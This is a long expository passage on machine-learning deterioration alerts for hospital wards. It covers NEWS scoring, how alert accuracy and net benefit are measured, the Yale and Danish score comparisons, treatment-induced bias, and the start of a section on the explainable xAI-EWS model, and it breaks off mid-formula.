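# Explainable deterioration alerts on hospital wards and the treatment they prompt

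## What a ward deterioration alert is and how it is judged

A ward deterioration alert is a message from hospital software warning staff that a patient on a general ward may soon become critically ill. The software estimates the risk from the patient's electronic record and notifies a nurse, a doctor or an emergency team when the estimate passes a set value, so that treatment can start earlier. Wards need these alerts more than intensive care units do, because hours can pass between one set of vital signs and the next. In intensive care, monitors run continuously and each nurse looks after very few patients.

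Nurses used paper versions of the same idea for years before hospitals began using machine learning. They add up points for abnormal vital signs, and the total determines whom they call. Any number of this kind is called an early warning score, whether a nurse or a computer calculates it.

### Deterioration and the cost of delay

*Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Kotula, Martin and colleagues, 2025) defines deterioration as an acute worsening that substantially raises a patient's short-term risk of death or serious harm. Hospital records have no field for this, so researchers count time-stamped events: death, cardiac arrest, or an unplanned move to intensive care. Kotula and colleagues counted death or a direct transfer from ward to intensive care within 24 hours. By that measure, 4.9% of about 532,000 adults at two American university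 hospitals deteriorated during their stay.

The measured rate of deterioration depends on the definition and the patients. *Association Between Intensive Care Unit Transfer Delay and Hospital Mortality* (Churpek, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2016) counted intensive care transfers and ward cardiac arrests at five hospitals and found 11,995 among 269,999 admissions, or 4.4%. *Patient Characteristics and Outcomes Associated With Unplanned Medical ICU Admissions*, which covers 2.9 million medical admissions and counts only direct transfers from a ward to a medical intensive care unit, gives 2.5%. There is no agreed standard definition, and the *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process* describes a plan to develop one. Transfers made up 97% of the events that Churpek and colleagues counted, and the decision to transfer a patient depends on whether a bed is free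 and who is on duty, as well as on how ill the patient is.

Delay matters because some common causes of deterioration, such as sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection) and respiratory failure, respond better to early treatment. To estimate the harm, Churpek and colleagues applied eCART, an early warning score computed from demographic data, vital signs and blood tests, to past patient records. They measured the time from when each patient first crossed a high cut-off to when they were transferred. Of the 3,789 patients who crossed it in the day before their transfer, 46% waited more than six hours. In that group 33.2% died in hospital, compared with 24.5% of those transferred sooner. Each additional hour of delay was associated with 3% higher odds of death, which compounds to about 43% higher odds over twelve hours.

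Doctors decided which patients waited, so these figures cannot establish the effect of the delay itself. The delayed patients had worse kidney function, and some may have received the right treatment on the ward and failed to improve. Churpek and colleagues had no data on treatment orders to check this. Adjusting for age, vital signs and laboratory values left the 3% unchanged, which supports an effect of delay, but other studies disagree. Among those tabulated in the systematic review *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality*, Molina and colleagues (2014) found about three times the odds of hospital death in patients who reached intensive care after a delay of up to a day, while O'Callaghan and colleagues (2012) found no significant difference after waits of more than three hours. Delay probably does some harm, but how much is uncertain.

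Churpek and colleagues also found that patients whose scores rose steeply went to intensive care sooner than those whose scores rose slowly. They think this is probably because staff notice a sudden collapse more readily than a slow decline. The finding bears directly on the case for software.

### Recognition and response

Since the mid-1990s hospitals have dealt with deterioration through rapid response systems, which have two parts. In the recognition part, or "afferent limb", ward staff measure vital signs, notice that a patient meets the criteria for a call, and make the call. In the response part, or "efferent limb", a rapid response team with critical-care skills comes to the bedside, assesses the patient, starts treatment and may arrange a transfer. Any such step up in care is called an escalation.

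Either part can fail. *Failure To Rescue*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), notes that after decades of using these systems, patients still deteriorate unnoticed and staff often call the team late or never. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of the recognition part and found that one cause of failure was that staff had not recorded vital signs. A late call may itself be dangerous. The textbook chapter *The Impact of Delayed Rapid Response System Activation* cites several studies in which patients who met the criteria but waited more than 15 minutes for the team had a higher risk of death.

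The American critical care society's guideline, *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU* (Honarmand, Sebat, Wax and fellow panellists, 2024), strongly recommends a hospital-wide team with explicit criteria for calling it. It also suggests that responders be able to discuss a patient's goals of care. This matters because up to a third of calls concern people near the end of life, for whom intensive care may be inappropriate.

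An alert only helps staff recognise deterioration. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* that identifying a patient is necessary for starting treatment but does not ensure that the treatment is right, particularly because most scores estimate general risk without identifying a disease.

### NEWS, a score that a nurse can add up

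The best-known hand-calculated score is the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, which Britain's Royal College of Physicians launched in 2012 to replace various local scores. The current version, NEWS2 (Royal College of Physicians, 2017), keeps the same basic scoring and thresholds but adds a category for confusion and a separate oxygen scale for patients with a type of chronic respiratory failure. Each of seven observations gets 0 to 3 points. The last two columns of the table show the scoring for an invented patient, a man with a chest infection who is breathing room air.

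| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 | 95 | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 | 96 | 1 |
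| Consciousness | Alert | | | Confused or less than alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 | 38.3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **6** |

None of his readings is alarming alone, but the total is above the key threshold of 5. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) says the nurse must inform the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment by a clinician competent in acute illness, and repeat the observations at least hourly. If he needs extra oxygen an hour later to keep his saturation at 95%, that adds 2 points. A total of 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care and airway skills, continuous monitoring, and a decision about transfer to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. A patient who scores 0 needs observations only every 12 hours. One who scores 1 to 4 needs them every four to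 six hours, and the nurse decides whether to do more. A single observation worth 3 points calls for hourly observations and a review by the medical team, whatever the total.

The working party behind NEWS reviewed existing scores, then adjusted the points based on clinical opinion. It chose the thresholds by checking how often each would trigger a call and how well it predicted death in hospital. Higher totals go with higher risk. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis, 30-day mortality was 5.5% for a first score of 0 to 4, 11.3% for 5 or 6, and 27.6% for 9 or more.

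NEWS is simple, but it leaves out age, blood tests and whether a reading is rising or falling, and its total is only as recent as the last round of observations.

### From the electronic record to an alert

A machine-learning alert uses the same vital signs, plus any other usable data in the electronic record. Kotula and colleagues used 55 inputs, including demographic data, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' documentation. Some developers also compute trends. Pulick and colleagues, for instance, gave two of their models the minimum, maximum and rate of change of certain measurements over the previous 24 hours.

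Much of this data is missing at any given moment because staff don't take blood every hour. Models usually carry the last known value forward. When a patient had no earlier value, Kotula and colleagues used the median of the patients on whom they developed the model, in effect assuming an ordinary result. They carried lactate and blood gas results, which go out of date quickly, forward for only 24 hours. Other models accept missing values, or take an extra input marking which values were measured. That marker can itself be informative, since doctors order some tests only when they are worried.

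Developers then train the model on past admissions. Each training example pairs what the record contained at one moment with a label, which is 1 if the patient died or went to intensive care within the next 24 hours and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its predicted risks fit the labels as closely as possible. The simplest common type, logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs much as NEWS does, except that the weights come from data. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and recurrent neural networks process a patient's measurements in time order. Developers must keep later information out of the inputs, or the model will perform better in testing than it can at the bedside. A fair test also uses patients from other hospitals. Kotula and colleagues, for example, trained on records from the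 University of Chicago and tested on records from the University of Wisconsin.

In live use, the software recalculates the risk at fixed intervals or whenever a new result arrives, and notifies someone if the risk is above a set value, the alert threshold. In the records that Pulick and colleagues used, the threshold marked the top 5% of eCART scores. Because each patient receives many scores, a larger share of hospital stays, about 10% (91,131 of 919,319), crossed the threshold at least once.

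The last step is to deliver the alert. It may appear as a colour on a list of patients, a pop-up in the record or a message to a phone, and it may go to the bedside nurse, the ward doctor or the rapid response team. Hospitals that use the same software can differ entirely in how they deliver alerts and who receives them.

An explanation, shown with the alert, lists the inputs that raised the patient's score. It usually comes from feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs that raised or lowered it. The recipient can use the explanation to check the alert against the patient's condition, discount the alert if it comes from a mistyped reading, and get a first hint of where to look for the cause.

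### How accurate an alert is

Sensitivity is the share of patients who deteriorate that the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients who stay stable that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are followed by deterioration, and it is the most important of the three measures for the nurse who answers the alerts.

If 20 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate, a model with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12 of them and misses 8. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 stable patients, or 49 people.

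| | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| No alert | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

So 12 of 61 alerts are right, or about one in five, from a model that is correct about 95% of stable patients. The cause is arithmetic: stable patients outnumber the others 49 to 1, and a small error rate among them swamps the true alerts. In general,

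positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who will deteriorate. On a ward where 50 in 1,000 deteriorate, the same model would be right in 39% of its alerts; where only 5 do, in 6%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that it will get the positive predictive value reported by another with sicker patients.

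Lowering the threshold catches more patients but produces more false alerts. When one of the models Kotula and colleagues tested flagged the riskiest 5% of observations, its sensitivity was 52% and its positive predictive value 12.5%. With 15% flagged, sensitivity rose to 71% and positive predictive value fell to 5.7%. By calculation from those figures, about one in 45 of the additional flags was right. How low to set the threshold depends on how much staff time false alerts take up and how much they add to alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to dismiss alerts after many useless ones. Net benefit subtracts false alerts, weighted by the harm they do, from true alerts to give a single number.

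Positive predictive values are hard to compare across studies because researchers count different things. Physicians in the study by Pulick and colleagues read the charts of 3,995 hospital stays in which eCART had crossed its threshold, and judged that 2,480 (62%) contained a real deterioration. Some of the rest were false alarms with ordinary causes, such as a heart rate that jumped when the patient got out of bed. The gap between 62% and 12.5% is weak evidence of which model is better, because the 62% is calculated per hospital stay and relies on a physician's judgement of deterioration, whereas the 12.5% is calculated per observation and counts only death or intensive care within a day.

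AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a patient who deteriorates is scored above one who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Papers report AUROC most prominently, but it can make a model look more useful than it is. Kotula and colleagues explain that when the outcome is rare, a model can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts. They preferred the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Of the six models they compared, the one that ranked first on this measure, at 0.208, ranked last on AUROC, at 0.859. The differences between the models were small, but the two measures give very different impressions of the same model's performance on the same patients.

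Lead time is the interval between an alert and the deterioration it predicts. In the records that Churpek and colleagues studied, the median time from a critical eCART score to transfer was 5.4 hours, and a quarter of patients had two hours or less. These times are upper limits on the useful warning, because an alert would have given no useful warning if the ward team was already treating the patient when the score became critical.

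### What each study design can show

In a retrospective comparison, researchers run a score over stored records and check it against what happened. They can measure its accuracy and lead time, and rank two scores on the same patients. The design cannot show that alerts benefit patients, because nobody received one. It also distorts the measured accuracy, because an alert counts as false if a nurse spotted the patient's deterioration and treated it in time to avoid a transfer.

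A before-and-after study compares patients' outcomes before and after a hospital switches the alerts on. It includes staff's responses to the alerts in practice, but anything else that changed in the meantime, such as staffing or the mix of patients, can be mistaken for an effect of the software. A trial by Jeddian and colleagues (2016) shows how large that error can be. The trial tested a critical care outreach service, not software, and hospital wards received the service in random order at staggered dates. Before adjustment, 4.86% of patients needed resuscitation without the service and 3.61% with it. After adjustment for time and for differences between wards, the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.48.

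Randomising by ward guards against this because researchers compare wards with and without alerts over the same months. They usually assign whole wards instead of single patients because a nurse who answers alerts for some patients may well change how she watches the others. But patients on one ward resemble each other, so randomising twenty wards yields much less information than randomising their thousands of patients individually would. Deaths and cardiac arrests are also rare, which limits the information further.

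Findings on rapid response teams differ by study design. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), a draft review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, found that 39 of 56 observational studies reported significantly fewer cardiac arrests after a hospital introduced such a system, but none of the three randomised trials did. Bias in the observational studies probably explains part of the difference, and the small size of the trials another part. In one trial, the confidence interval ran from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of cardiac arrest to a 50% increase.

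Most of the evidence on automated ward alerts comes from before-and-after studies. *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad, Chia and co-authors, 2025) covers 18 studies found in a literature search up to April 2024, of which 15 were before-and-after comparisons and two were randomised trials. Among patients who met the alert threshold, cardiac arrests were 40% lower with alerts, based on two before-and-after studies. In a pooled analysis of both designs, deaths in hospital were 20% lower, with a confidence interval from 38% fewer to 5% more.

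## Machine learning against a hand-calculated score: Yale and Denmark

Two of the largest retrospective comparisons of early warning scores seem to conflict on how much machine learning adds to NEWS. A machine-learning score produced about half as many false alerts as NEWS at the same sensitivity in seven American hospitals. Another machine-learning score, tested at fifteen Danish hospitals, improved on NEWS by fewer than 2 patients in 10,000.

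### Six scores at seven Yale hospitals

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays in the Yale New Haven Health System between March 2019 and November 2023. NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) were simple points totals. The other three were commercial products: the Rothman Index, the Epic Deterioration Index and the fifth version of eCART, which uses gradient-boosted trees and, according to Inside Precision Medicine, 97 inputs. Epic's record systems covered 48% of American acute-care beds in 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared eCART and the Rothman Index as medical devices but not Epic's index, and Epic had published no peer-reviewed account of how it developed and tested the index.

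Deterioration meant death on the ward or a direct transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, and it occurred in 4.6% of stays. To stop patients with many observations from dominating the results, the researchers drew one observation at random from each stay and repeated the draw 100 times.

They also had to find comparable cut-offs, because a 5 on NEWS can't be compared directly with a 41 on Epic's index. For a moderate-risk alert, they chose the cut-off on each score with the sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS of 5, which is about 50%. For a high-risk alert, they matched the specificity of a NEWS of 7, which is 98.5%.

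| Score | AUROC | Positive predictive value, moderate | Positive predictive value, high | Median lead time, moderate (hours) | Median lead time, high (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 22 | 11 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 28 | 6 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31 | 8 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 20 | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 31 | 1 |
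| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 26 | 5 |

At the moderate cut-off, about one in six eCART alerts was correct, compared with one in ten or eleven for NEWS and one in sixteen for Epic's index. The figure for MEWS is a little too favourable because its nearest available cut-off had a sensitivity of only 44%.

When whole stays are counted, a NEWS of 5 or more would have triggered an alert in 115,301 stays and caught 14,055 of the 16,693 deteriorations. eCART would have triggered one in 73,761 stays and caught 13,989. It would have missed 66 more deteriorations, but staff would have had to check patients in 41,540 fewer stays. At the high cut-off, eCART would have caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and flagged 4,809 fewer stays.

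The lead times need careful reading because the researchers entered zero for every deterioration that a score never flagged. At its high cut-off, the Rothman Index missed 52.5% of the patients who deteriorated, so its median lead time had to be zero, however early it flagged the rest. Epic's index missed 46%, which largely explains its median of one hour. At the moderate cut-off, the median first NEWS alert came 31 hours before the event. This is outside the 24-hour window, so an alert that early counts as false in the calculation of positive predictive value.

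Edelson and colleagues give two likely reasons for eCART's lead. Gradient-boosted trees handle missing values well, along with inputs that matter only in combination. eCART also includes trends, which help it avoid false alerts on patients whose readings are always abnormal, such as those with a permanently irregular heartbeat. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs, the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, appear in none of the other five scores.

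Edelson owns equity in AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, and both she and Churpek receive royalties on its patent through the University of Chicago. Their co-authors at Yale reported no such interests. There was less room for bias because the team picked five of the six scores in advance, tied every cut-off to NEWS, and found eCART ahead at all seven hospitals. eCART's advantage also fits earlier research. *MultiCardioNet*, a paper on a model for intensive care, cites an earlier review by Linnen and colleagues in which statistical models had a mean AUROC of 0.80, against 0.73 for points totals. Staff had to assess 4.9 patients to find one true case with the models and 7.1 with the points totals. A group with no stake in eCART still needs to confirm the size of its lead.

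That objection applies less to the finding that two commercial products did poorly against NEWS, a free score, though the results were mixed. Epic's index had a lower AUROC than NEWS at all seven hospitals. The Rothman Index was about level with NEWS, slightly ahead at three hospitals and behind at three. Earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, which defined deterioration differently, had found Epic's index ahead of NEWS. An alert with weak accuracy may still be useful. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a hospital programme built on Epic's index that had fewer deaths.

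### Four scores at fifteen Danish hospitals

The Danish study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it covered 2,080,765 hospital encounters by 825,200 patients from 2018 to 2023. The 2025 preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, gave slightly larger totals of 2.16 million admissions and 829,610 patients. The outcome was death within 24 hours and did not include transfers to intensive care.

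The researchers compared NEWS with two simpler scores and one much more complex model. The AUROCs below are those of the preprint.

| Score | Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |
| NEWS | All seven observations | 0.902 |
| DEWS | NEWS-Light plus age and sex | 0.908 |
| XGB-EWS | Vital signs, age, sex, blood tests and medical history | 0.932 |

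XGB-EWS uses gradient-boosted trees, and its medical history comes from text that a language model has turned into numbers. It clearly has the best AUROC of the four, but the researchers calculated net benefit to find out how many more patients a hospital would correctly identify by using it.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ n) − (false alerts ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p),

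where n is the number of patients and p is the threshold, the lowest risk at which staff would want an alert. The threshold also fixes the price of a false alert. Staff who want to hear about every patient with a 5% risk accept 19 false alerts for each true one, so a false alert costs them 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or one nineteenth of the value of a true alert.

Suppose a hospital applies a score to 10,000 patients at a 5% threshold and gets 40 true alerts and 400 false ones. At that threshold, 19 false alerts offset one true alert, so the 400 false alerts offset 400 ÷ 19, or about 21, true ones. The net benefit is 40 − 21 = 19 per 10,000 patients, or 0.0019 per patient. The hospital is as well off as if the score had produced 19 true alerts and no false ones.

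A score is worth having only if its net benefit is higher than that of alerting on nobody and that of alerting on everybody. Alerting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. If 60 of the 10,000 patients will deteriorate, alerting on everybody has a net benefit of 60 − (9,940 ÷ 19), or about −463.

The right threshold depends on the treatment and on how busy the staff are. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (2019) derives the threshold from the clinician's own ratio of harm to benefit. A ratio of w gives a threshold of w ÷ (1 + w), so a ratio of one nineteenth gives a threshold of 5%. Researchers usually calculate net benefit at a range of thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve, so each hospital can look up the net benefit at its own threshold.

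### The gain in Denmark

XGB-EWS had a higher net benefit than NEWS, by 1.9 per 10,000 patients at the threshold most favourable to XGB-EWS, according to the published figures. The difference in the preprint was 1.8. The results vary greatly with how ill the patients already were.

| Patients | XGB-EWS compared with NEWS, per 10,000 | NEWS-Light compared with NEWS, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.9 | −1.7 (preprint) |
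| NEWS of 0 to 4 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | +78.1 | −60.2 |

A gain of 1.9 could mean, for example, that the model flags 1.9 more of the patients who die with no extra false alerts, or that it flags the same deaths with about 36 fewer false alerts per 10,000 patients at a 5% threshold. Over all the Danish encounters, 1.9 per 10,000 comes to roughly 395 extra identifications, or about 80 a year across fifteen hospitals. *Complex models, marginal benefits* notes that only some of these identifications would save lives.

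Yesil concludes that hospitals should use simplified scores for low-risk patients and save complex models for those already unstable. The figures support this less firmly than they seem to. A patient with a NEWS of 7 already qualifies for an emergency assessment, so a better model mostly helps staff rank patients they should be seeing anyway. That could be valuable when one team has five calls at once, but it doesn't help staff find patients nobody has noticed. An unnoticed decline is most likely among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and in that group the gain was 0.9 per 10,000.

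The case for dropping blood pressure and temperature has a similar weakness. The preprint estimates that NEWS-Light would save about three minutes per patient encounter, equal to 98 full-time posts a year. But the researchers sorted patients into risk groups by their full NEWS, which includes both readings. A nurse has therefore already measured the blood pressure of any patient with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and, in most cases, found it close to normal. The loss of 0.1 per 10,000 in that group doesn't show what would happen if nobody had taken the reading. The preprint calls for randomised trials of NEWS-Light against NEWS, which could show this.

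### Why both studies can be right

Applying the same formula to the Yale figures removes much of the disagreement. In every 10,000 Yale observations, eCART's moderate cut-off produces about 330 alerts and a NEWS of 5 produces 600, with 57 true alerts in each case. Subtracting one nineteenth of the false alerts from the true ones gives a net benefit of about 43 for eCART and 28 for NEWS. The difference of 14 per 10,000 comes entirely from fewer false alerts. It is still several times the Danish figure, but much less dramatic than a near doubling of the positive predictive value.

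The choice of outcome probably explains much of the remaining difference. A score's net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who have the event. At Yale, death or transfer within 24 hours followed about 1.1% of observations. Death alone is rarer, so the maximum net benefit is lower. Death is also easier to predict, because patients' vital signs are often abnormal in the last day of life. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.902 for death in Denmark, compared with 0.829 for death or transfer at Yale. Edelson and colleagues also found that the scores generally did best at predicting death within 12 hours.

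The large Danish gain among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more adds little to the overall average because few patients score that high. At Yale, only 1.8% of observations scored 7 or more. If the Danish share were similar, a gain of 78.1 per 10,000 in that group would add 1.4 per 10,000 to the overall average.

The models differ as well, and eCART may be better than XGB-EWS. Only a test of both on the same patients could settle that. For now, a hospital has reason to expect fewer false alerts from a model like eCART, but it should expect to find very few more of the dying patients whom NEWS misses.

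### How treatment distorts the comparison

Both studies used records of patients under treatment, and treatment changes the outcome that a score has to predict. Suppose that a score flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would die within a day without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save 20 of the 30. The records now show 10 deaths and 90 apparent false alarms, a positive predictive value of 10% instead of 30%. A second score flags 100 other patients, 15 of whom die regardless of treatment. Its positive predictive value of 15% looks better, although acting on it would save nobody.

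In *The early warning paradox*, Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem with data from King's College Hospital in London. They tested how well a patient's age and level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, each predicted death within 24 hours on its own. Age predicted death far better than haemoglobin, which did no better than chance. Yet a low haemoglobin can mean that a patient is bleeding, which doctors can treat, whereas they cannot treat age. The paper asks whether a doctor called about an anaemic patient should instead go and see the oldest patient on the ward.

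The Danish AUROCs can mislead in a similar way. Removing blood pressure and temperature from NEWS and adding age and sex raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.908. This does not mean that a nurse learns more from a patient's age than from their blood pressure. Age does not change when a patient deteriorates, and staff respond to low blood pressure, which weakens its apparent link with death.

Doctors order more tests and observations when they are worried about a patient, so a model that receives those orders can also predict deterioration accurately just because the orders reflect that worry. In that case, the team already knows about the patient when the alert arrives. Retrospective accuracy doesn't distinguish this from real early detection, and Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether any of their six scores found patients whom clinicians had missed.

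At Yale, treatment may have affected some scores more than others. Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, whereas the researchers calculated the other four afterwards. If a nurse saw a high Epic score and acted in time to prevent deterioration, that score counted as a false alarm. Comparing hospitals gives a rough check, because rapid response nurses received alerts on their phones at only four of the seven. eCART's AUROC exceeded that of Epic's index by 0.067 to 0.098 at those four and by 0.075 to 0.139 at the other three. If the phone alerts had lowered the index's AUROC by prompting treatment, the gap should have been wider where nurses received them. This is reassuring about the phone alerts, but staff at the other three hospitals could still see the scores on screen.

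### Weighting for treatment

The Danish researchers tried to correct for treatment with propensity score weighting. In its usual form, this method estimates each patient's chance of receiving a treatment (the propensity score) from everything in the record, then gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. If eight of ten similar patients received the treatment, each of the other two counts five times, so together they represent all ten. The weighted data approximate a hospital where nobody received the treatment, which is the situation an alert needs to predict.

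For this to work, the record must contain every fact that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's chance of dying, and it often doesn't. A doctor may treat a patient sooner because he looks grey and frightened, but not write down either observation. Yesil makes the same point about undocumented bedside decisions.

The estimate also requires untreated patients of every kind, but very ill patients almost always receive treatment. If 98 of 100 patients in severe shock are treated, the other two count fifty times each, and the result depends heavily on what happened to them. These two are unlikely to be typical, because doctors often withhold intensive treatment from a patient who is close to death or has declined it. The untreated patients may therefore die at a higher rate than the treated ones would have without treatment. Both problems are greatest at a NEWS of 7 or more,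 the group with the largest reported gain, so the figure of 78.1 is probably less reliable than the small gain among low-risk patients.

Adding treatment data to the model wouldn't by itself remove the problem. Ellis and colleagues point out that doctors give blood transfusions to patients who are bleeding, so a model could learn that transfusion predicts death. The transfusion then raises the haemoglobin, which affects whether the doctor orders another. A single weight per patient cannot account for this sequence. Researchers have to model each decision in turn, and each step requires its own assumptions about what the record leaves out.

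### Feedback once the alert is live

Switching the alert on changes the data again. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, set out what past records can still reveal. In the simplest case, a model makes one prediction per patient and the records come from a time before anyone acted on it. The number of deteriorations an alert would prevent is then

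prevented = (1 − ρ) × true alerts,

where ρ is the risk with the response divided by the risk without it. A response that halves the risk has a ρ of 0.5, so 100 true alerts would prevent 50 deteriorations. Since ρ can't fall below zero, the number of true alerts is the most that the system could ever prevent.

The formula also justifies ranking two models by their true alerts, but only if the response helps all patients equally. If one model flags patients who cannot be saved and another flags the same number who would recover with treatment, they have the same sensitivity, but the second is far more valuable to the hospital.

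Ward software makes a prediction every hour or so, which makes the reasoning much harder. Suppose the software raises an alert at ten o'clock, a nurse gives fluids and the patient's blood pressure recovers by noon. Every later reading depends on that first alert, and records from before the software arrived contain nothing comparable. Each new prediction doubles the number of possible alert histories, so a day of hourly predictions allows more than 16 million. One fairly safe method is to count only the first alert in each stay, which gives an upper limit on the deteriorations the system could prevent. The Yale counts by whole stay are close to this. On that reading, eCART alerts at the moderate cut-off could have prevented at most 13,989 deteriorations beyond those staff were already preventing.

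When staff respond well to an alert, its measured accuracy falls, because the patients it helped to save are counted as false alarms. Ellis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a perfect warning system finds only reversible declines and staff avert every preventable death. A high score would then go with a lower risk of dying. Retraining the model on the hospital's new records could harm patients. The model would learn that falling blood pressure is usually followed by recovery, lower its estimate of the risk, and stop alerting staff to the patients they had been saving.

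Alerts can also appear more accurate than they are. If a study counts transfers as deterioration, an alert that persuades a doctor to transfer a patient is counted as correct, whether or not the patient needed the transfer. Edelson and colleagues suspect something like this happened in the Vanderbilt study, which counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration. Clinicians who could see Epic's index may have made some of those calls because of it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a related feedback loop in a model's inputs. If a model treats frequent vital-sign checks as a sign of danger, and its alerts lead nurses to check more often, each alert can raise the next score.

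Randomisation avoids most of these problems. Schuler and colleagues suggest having the software calculate its score for everyone but send alerts for only some patients, so that researchers can compare outcomes directly instead of inferring them from the score's accuracy. Ellis and colleagues cite two such trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. With the alerts, doctors in the first trial used more of the recommended care for kidney injury, and doctors in the second stopped more of the drugs that can damage the kidneys. Neither trial found that patients did better. At non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6% of patients died with the alerts and 8.6% without them.

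## How an alert explains itself: the Danish explainable early warning score

A nurse who adds up a NEWS of 6 can see on the chart which readings produced it. A neural network combines hundreds of numbers in ways that nobody can follow by eye, so a nurse who receives a 76% risk of sepsis from one can't tell which readings led to it. Some developers therefore add a second piece of software that works out which readings mattered to each prediction.

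*Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system of this kind from Aarhus in Denmark, called xAI-EWS, for "explainable AI early warning score". Developers of earlier intensive-care models had identified important inputs using attention, a component that gives some hours or inputs more weight than others. The Danish team instead traced each prediction back through the network to the readings. Most later systems use another method, Shapley values, but the two methods have a lot in common, including their limits.

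### The data and the three conditions

Lauritsen and colleagues used hospital records from 2012 to 2017 covering 163,050 admissions of 66,288 adults living in four Danish municipalities. They trained a separate model for each of three conditions instead of predicting deterioration in general, so an alert would at least indicate a suspected problem.

| Condition | Share of admissions | How the researchers identified it |
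|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.44% | Staff took cultures and gave antibiotics, and the patient's organ-failure score (SOFA) rose by 2 points or more |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.75% | Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, rose by 26.5 μmol/l within 48 hours or to 1.5 times the patient's usual level |
| Acute lung injury | 1.68% | Staff started non-invasive ventilation or continuous positive airway pressure |

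The lung definition is a stand-in, because the records lacked the oxygen measurements needed for a proper diagnosis. With this definition, the lung model learned to predict a treatment decision. The sepsis definition has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a patient could not count as a case unless someone suspected infection.

The models used 27 laboratory results and six vital signs as inputs. Emergency physicians chose them to keep the explanations simple enough for clinicians and engineers to discuss. The researchers accepted that more inputs might have improved accuracy.

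### From the record to a risk, and back again

For each prediction, the software takes the previous 24 hours of the record and averages the readings within each hour, producing a grid of 24 hours by 33 measurements. A temporal convolutional network then slides small filters along the time axis, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values from nearby hours. One filter might respond strongly when the pulse climbs while blood pressure falls. Each filter uses only the current hour and earlier ones, and the later layers skip hours so that a few layers can span the whole day. The network averages each filter's output over time and converts the averages into a probability.

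The explanation comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which runs through the same network in reverse. It starts with the network's output, just before the conversion to a probability, and treats it as an amount of "relevance" to share out. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from unit j to unit i = Rⱼ × (aᵢ × wᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of a × w over all units feeding j),

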